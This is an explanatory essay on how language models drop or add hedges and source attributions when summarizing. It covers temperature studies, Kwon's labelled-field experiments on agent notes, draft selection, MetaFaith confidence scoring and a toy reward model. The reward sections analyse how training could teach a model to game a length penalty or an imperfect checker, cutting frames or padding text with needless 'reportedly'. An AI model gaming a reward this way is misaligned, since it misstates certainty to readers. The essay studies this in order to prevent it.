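Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a temperature of zero for important summaries. In their data, summaries at zero were "76% less likely" to contain a generalized conclusion than summaries at 0.7. This figure is a reduction in odds, so if half the summaries at 0.7 had a generalized conclusion, about 19% would at zero. The estimate comes from 400 of the 4,900 summaries.

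Belem and colleagues found the reverse. Their main experiments used a temperature of 1 and excluded the least likely words. When they switched to greedy decoding, distortion rose by 9% to 20% across models, with the largest increase in Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the additional shifts were towards certainty.

A made-up example shows how both results could be right. Suppose the source says "may reduce", and at a temperature of 1 a model writes "reduces" 60% of the time and "may reduce" 40% of the time. The model loses the hedge in 60% of rewrites at a temperature of 1, in 64% at 0.7 and in all of them at zero. If the two percentages are swapped, it loses the hedge in 40%, 36% and none. Lowering the temperature makes the likeliest wording even more likely, which helps when that wording is faithful to the source but hurts when it is a stock phrase such as "researchers have discovered".

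Models asked to summarize an abstract may mostly stay close to its wording, while models asked to reword a single sentence may mostly use the stock phrase. To find out, someone would have to score the same outputs for both certainty and scope at several temperatures. Until then, neither result justifies a general rule. Many people couldn't follow one anyway, because most chat applications don't let users change the temperature.

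### Labelled fields in an agent's notes

Unlike most people who ask for a summary, an agent's developer controls the format of the stored notes. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon tested whether a note's status survives better in its own labelled field than in brackets after the claim.

The idea came from a failed repair. Kwon ran a detector on ten notes and asked a model to put back whatever frames they had lost. The model changed eight of the notes, which took 23% more input, but none of the final memories improved. In four notes it had restored the status in brackets, as in "(per informal report)", and the next round of shortening cut all four out again. The other four happened to have the status on a labelled line, and three of those survived. Eight notes were too few to be conclusive, so Kwon designed a controlled experiment.

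Kwon wrote 60 claims of different kinds, each in two forms. For the port, they would look roughly like this:

- Field: "The operator skipped two checks. / SOURCE: the inspector / CERTAINTY: unverified"
- Brackets: "The operator skipped two checks (per the inspector; unverified)."

A model then had to compress each note, along with seven unrelated ones, into 25 words total, or 12 in a harder version. Everything except the form was the same. Another copy of the model, which saw only the result, judged whether the claim appeared as established fact, appeared with its status, or was missing. Each form had 360 trials per model. The table combines the two word limits, and the last two columns are calculated from Kwon's counts.

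| Model and form | Status kept (%) | Stored as plain fact (%) | Claim dropped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, field | 30.3 | 14.4 | 55.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, brackets | 14.4 | 22.2 | 63.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, field | 56.1 | 8.1 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, brackets | 40.8 | 25.0 | 34.2 |

On both models, the field kept the status about 15 percentage points more often than brackets did. The advantage was spread across many claims. On Haiku, the field did better on 37 claims and brackets on 2. On Sonnet, the field did better on 30 and brackets on 8. The rest were ties.

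Even with the field, Haiku kept the status less than a third of the time. But most of its failures were omitted claims, as expected when eight notes have to fit into 25 words, and readers can't mistake an omitted claim for fact. Among the claims that stayed in the summaries, Haiku kept the status of 68% with the field and 39% with brackets, while Sonnet kept 87% and 62%. This comparison is rougher because different claims stayed in each case.

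The word limits matter as much as the format. Kwon's first version asked for one or two sentences about a single short note, and the model lost nothing because it did not need to cut anything. The field's advantage was small when the limits were looser. Allowing longer memories may therefore help more than relabelling very short ones, if the developer can accept the extra storage and reading time.

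But making the original note longer didn't help. Kwon tried further versions of each note to see which property of the field made the difference. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the share of notes that kept their status.

| Change to the note | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Label the source and the certainty | +9.7 | +12.8 |
| Take the status out of brackets | +6.7 | +12.8 |
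| Write the status in full sentences | +12.5 | +0.6 |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | +0.8 | −10.3 |

Labels helped both models. Full sentences helped Haiku most but made almost no difference to Sonnet, so a developer who tested only one model would have been wrong about the other. The irrelevant sentence seemed to harm Sonnet's memories, but the effect reversed when Kwon rescored them with the word-list detector, so it is only safe to conclude that extra length doesn't help. Overall, Kwon couldn't detect a difference between the labelled field and plain full sentences such as "This came from the inspector. It is unverified."

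The main result has held up better than most in this area. Kwon wrote 60 new claims, published a prediction and a decision rule before running anything, and got almost the same difference on Haiku (28.6% with the field, 13.1% with brackets). That precaution was worthwhile, because an earlier version with ten claims had shown a difference of under 4 points and a split between model families that later disappeared. Kwon also labelled 50 of the memories by hand and agreed with the judge model on 43. But one person wrote every claim, and both models come from Anthropic.

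Claims with conflicting sources did worst. In one, a client relationship belonged to the Helsinki office according to the sales team, but to Berlin according to the account plan. A single source field has to fit both sources into one phrase, and shortening can damage that phrase as easily as one in brackets. Adding room for a second source would be the obvious fix, but Kwon hasn't tested it.

Another advantage of fields is that a program can check whether they are there. Kwon's released checker rejects a record if the conversation contains a hedge and the certainty field is "asserted", or if the conversation names a speaker and the source field is empty. The program still has to find hedges and attributions in the conversation, where word lists miss about half of them, but it no longer has to find them in the note as well.

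The certainty field allows four values: asserted, hedged, rumor and unverified. None fits the port's flood drill or the novel. A model forced to label "east gate fails" would probably choose "asserted", which would make the error look official. It would be a small change to add a field for the kind of source, with values such as "drill" and "fiction". But a label that survives summarization helps only if the agent acts on it. In Kwon's earlier tests, agents often ignored "reportedly", and checking a second source was more reliable protection.

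### Choosing between drafts, and training

Belem and colleagues suggest going beyond instructions by comparing each rewrite with its source. A program could request several drafts, have a judge compare each one with the original, and discard those that changed the certainty. If 40% of drafts were distorted and the errors were independent, all four drafts in a set would be distorted only 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴). But the errors wouldn't be independent, because a model that distorts a sentence once will probably distort it again, and the judge also makes mistakes. The method also multiplies the computation needed for each summary, which may be acceptable for a radiology report but excessive for a phone alert.

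Training could build the same preference into the model. Belem and colleagues list the main options but tried none of them.

Supervised training would show a model many source texts, each paired with a rewrite that keeps its frame, and teach the model to imitate the rewrites. Using ordinary science news as the rewrites would teach the model some of the exaggeration that the training is meant to prevent. The doctors' digest that Peters and Chin-Yee used for comparison is a better candidate, since its summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The digest contains no drills, novels or court cases, so other kinds of text would need their own examples.

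Preference training would use pairs of rewrites of the same source, with one marked as better. The two should differ in little besides how they frame the claim, or the model may learn to prefer length or a formal tone. The pairs also have to cover both errors, dropping a frame the source has and adding one it lacks. When the source is an allegation, "The inspector alleges that the operator skipped two checks" should beat "The operator skipped two checks". When the source is the port's own log, "The port held a flood drill" should beat "The port reportedly held a flood drill". A collection with only the first type of pair would teach the model that more doubt is always better.

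The rest of the preference data could also counteract preference pairs about frames. In the Tulu-3 models, that other data had encouraged silent reversals.

A third option is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and a program adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score could include a penalty whenever a judge finds that an answer is more or less certain than its source. But a judge that compares only certainty would not penalize an answer that presents a novel's events as news, so training on its scores would not correct that error. Penman's method for editing the training updates addresses a different problem, how a model learns from fiction in its training data.

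### The model's own doubt

Much research with a similar name has a different aim. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, call a model faithful when its words match its own confidence, whatever any source may claim. Their score for a response with N statements is

F = 1 − (1/N) Σₙ |dec(Aₙ) − conf(Aₙ)|,

where dec is how decisive the wording of statement Aₙ is, from 0 to 1, and conf is the model's confidence in it. They estimate confidence by asking the same question 20 more times and checking how often the new answers support the statement.

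Across 16 models, Liu and colleagues found that this match was generally poor and that plain requests to express uncertainty helped only a little. They then had one model write instructions for another to reflect on its confidence before answering, which raised the score by up to 61%. Other researchers have trained models on examples that contain expressions of uncertainty.

These methods could make summaries worse. Suppose a model is 90% confident that the operator skipped two checks. "The operator skipped two checks" has a decisiveness of about 1, so its score is 1 − |1 − 0.9| = 0.9. If a judge gives "The inspector alleges that the operator skipped two checks" a decisiveness of 0.5 about the same claim, the score is 1 − |0.5 − 0.9| = 0.6. A model that learned to maximize F would drop the attribution, even though the source contained only an allegation.

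The conflict would disappear if the judge scored the whole statement "the inspector alleges this", since the model can be nearly certain that she does. A developer who wants both good summaries and honest answers therefore has to tell the judge whose confidence each sentence expresses.

### A toy reward

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a reward for keeping frames has to be large enough, and why it also has to penalize unnecessary doubt. Suppose training subtracts 0.01 for each word, to keep summaries short, and a penalty λ if the summary loses a frame. One summary of the port texts has 40 words. Another, otherwise equally good, has 34 because it leaves out "the inspector alleges" and "in the drill".

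| Summary | Cost of length | Frame penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 words, frames kept | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 34 words, frames lost | 0.34 | λ | −0.34 − λ |

The longer summary scores higher only if the penalty λ is greater than 0.06. With a smaller penalty, training teaches the model to cut the frames, even if nobody prefers exaggeration. If human raters also give the more decisive summary a bonus of 0.05, λ has to exceed 0.11.

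An imperfect checker raises the threshold for λ further. If it detects only half of the lost frames, the penalty applies to only that half, so λ has to exceed 0.12 even without the raters' bonus. That detection rate is realistic, since one of the model judges in Kwon's tests found half of the bad notes.

A larger penalty can also teach the model to add "reportedly" to plain facts. Suppose the source states plainly that the port held a drill, the checker wrongly reports a lost frame in some fraction f of correct summaries, and adding "reportedly" always satisfies it. The extra word adds a length penalty of 0.01. With λ slightly above 0.12, adding it lowers the expected total penalty once f exceeds about 8%. An equal penalty for added frames, even if the checker caught only half of them, would raise that threshold to about 58%.

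Even if a single needless "reportedly" does little harm, readers of a news summary with one in every sentence can't tell a rumour from a confirmed death toll. The experiment with hedged answers suggested that needless doubt can also leave a reader's mistaken belief uncorrected. Doctors have a similar problem when a summary describes a clear fracture as a possible one.

Companies also have a commercial reason to cut caveats. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant "reduces unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". That covers both excessive caution and overstatement, and many of the caveats that annoy users are the assistant's own. But "may" looks the same whether the assistant added it or a radiologist wrote it in the original report. Training that penalizes caveats without comparing them to the source would remove both kinds.

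A single attribution can cover a list of ten failings, and with a penalty of 0.01 per word, it lowers the reward far less than ten separate ones. A sensible reward would let the model learn to use one attribution for the whole list, but only if the checker reads the whole summary. A checker that examines each line separately would report ten lost frames.
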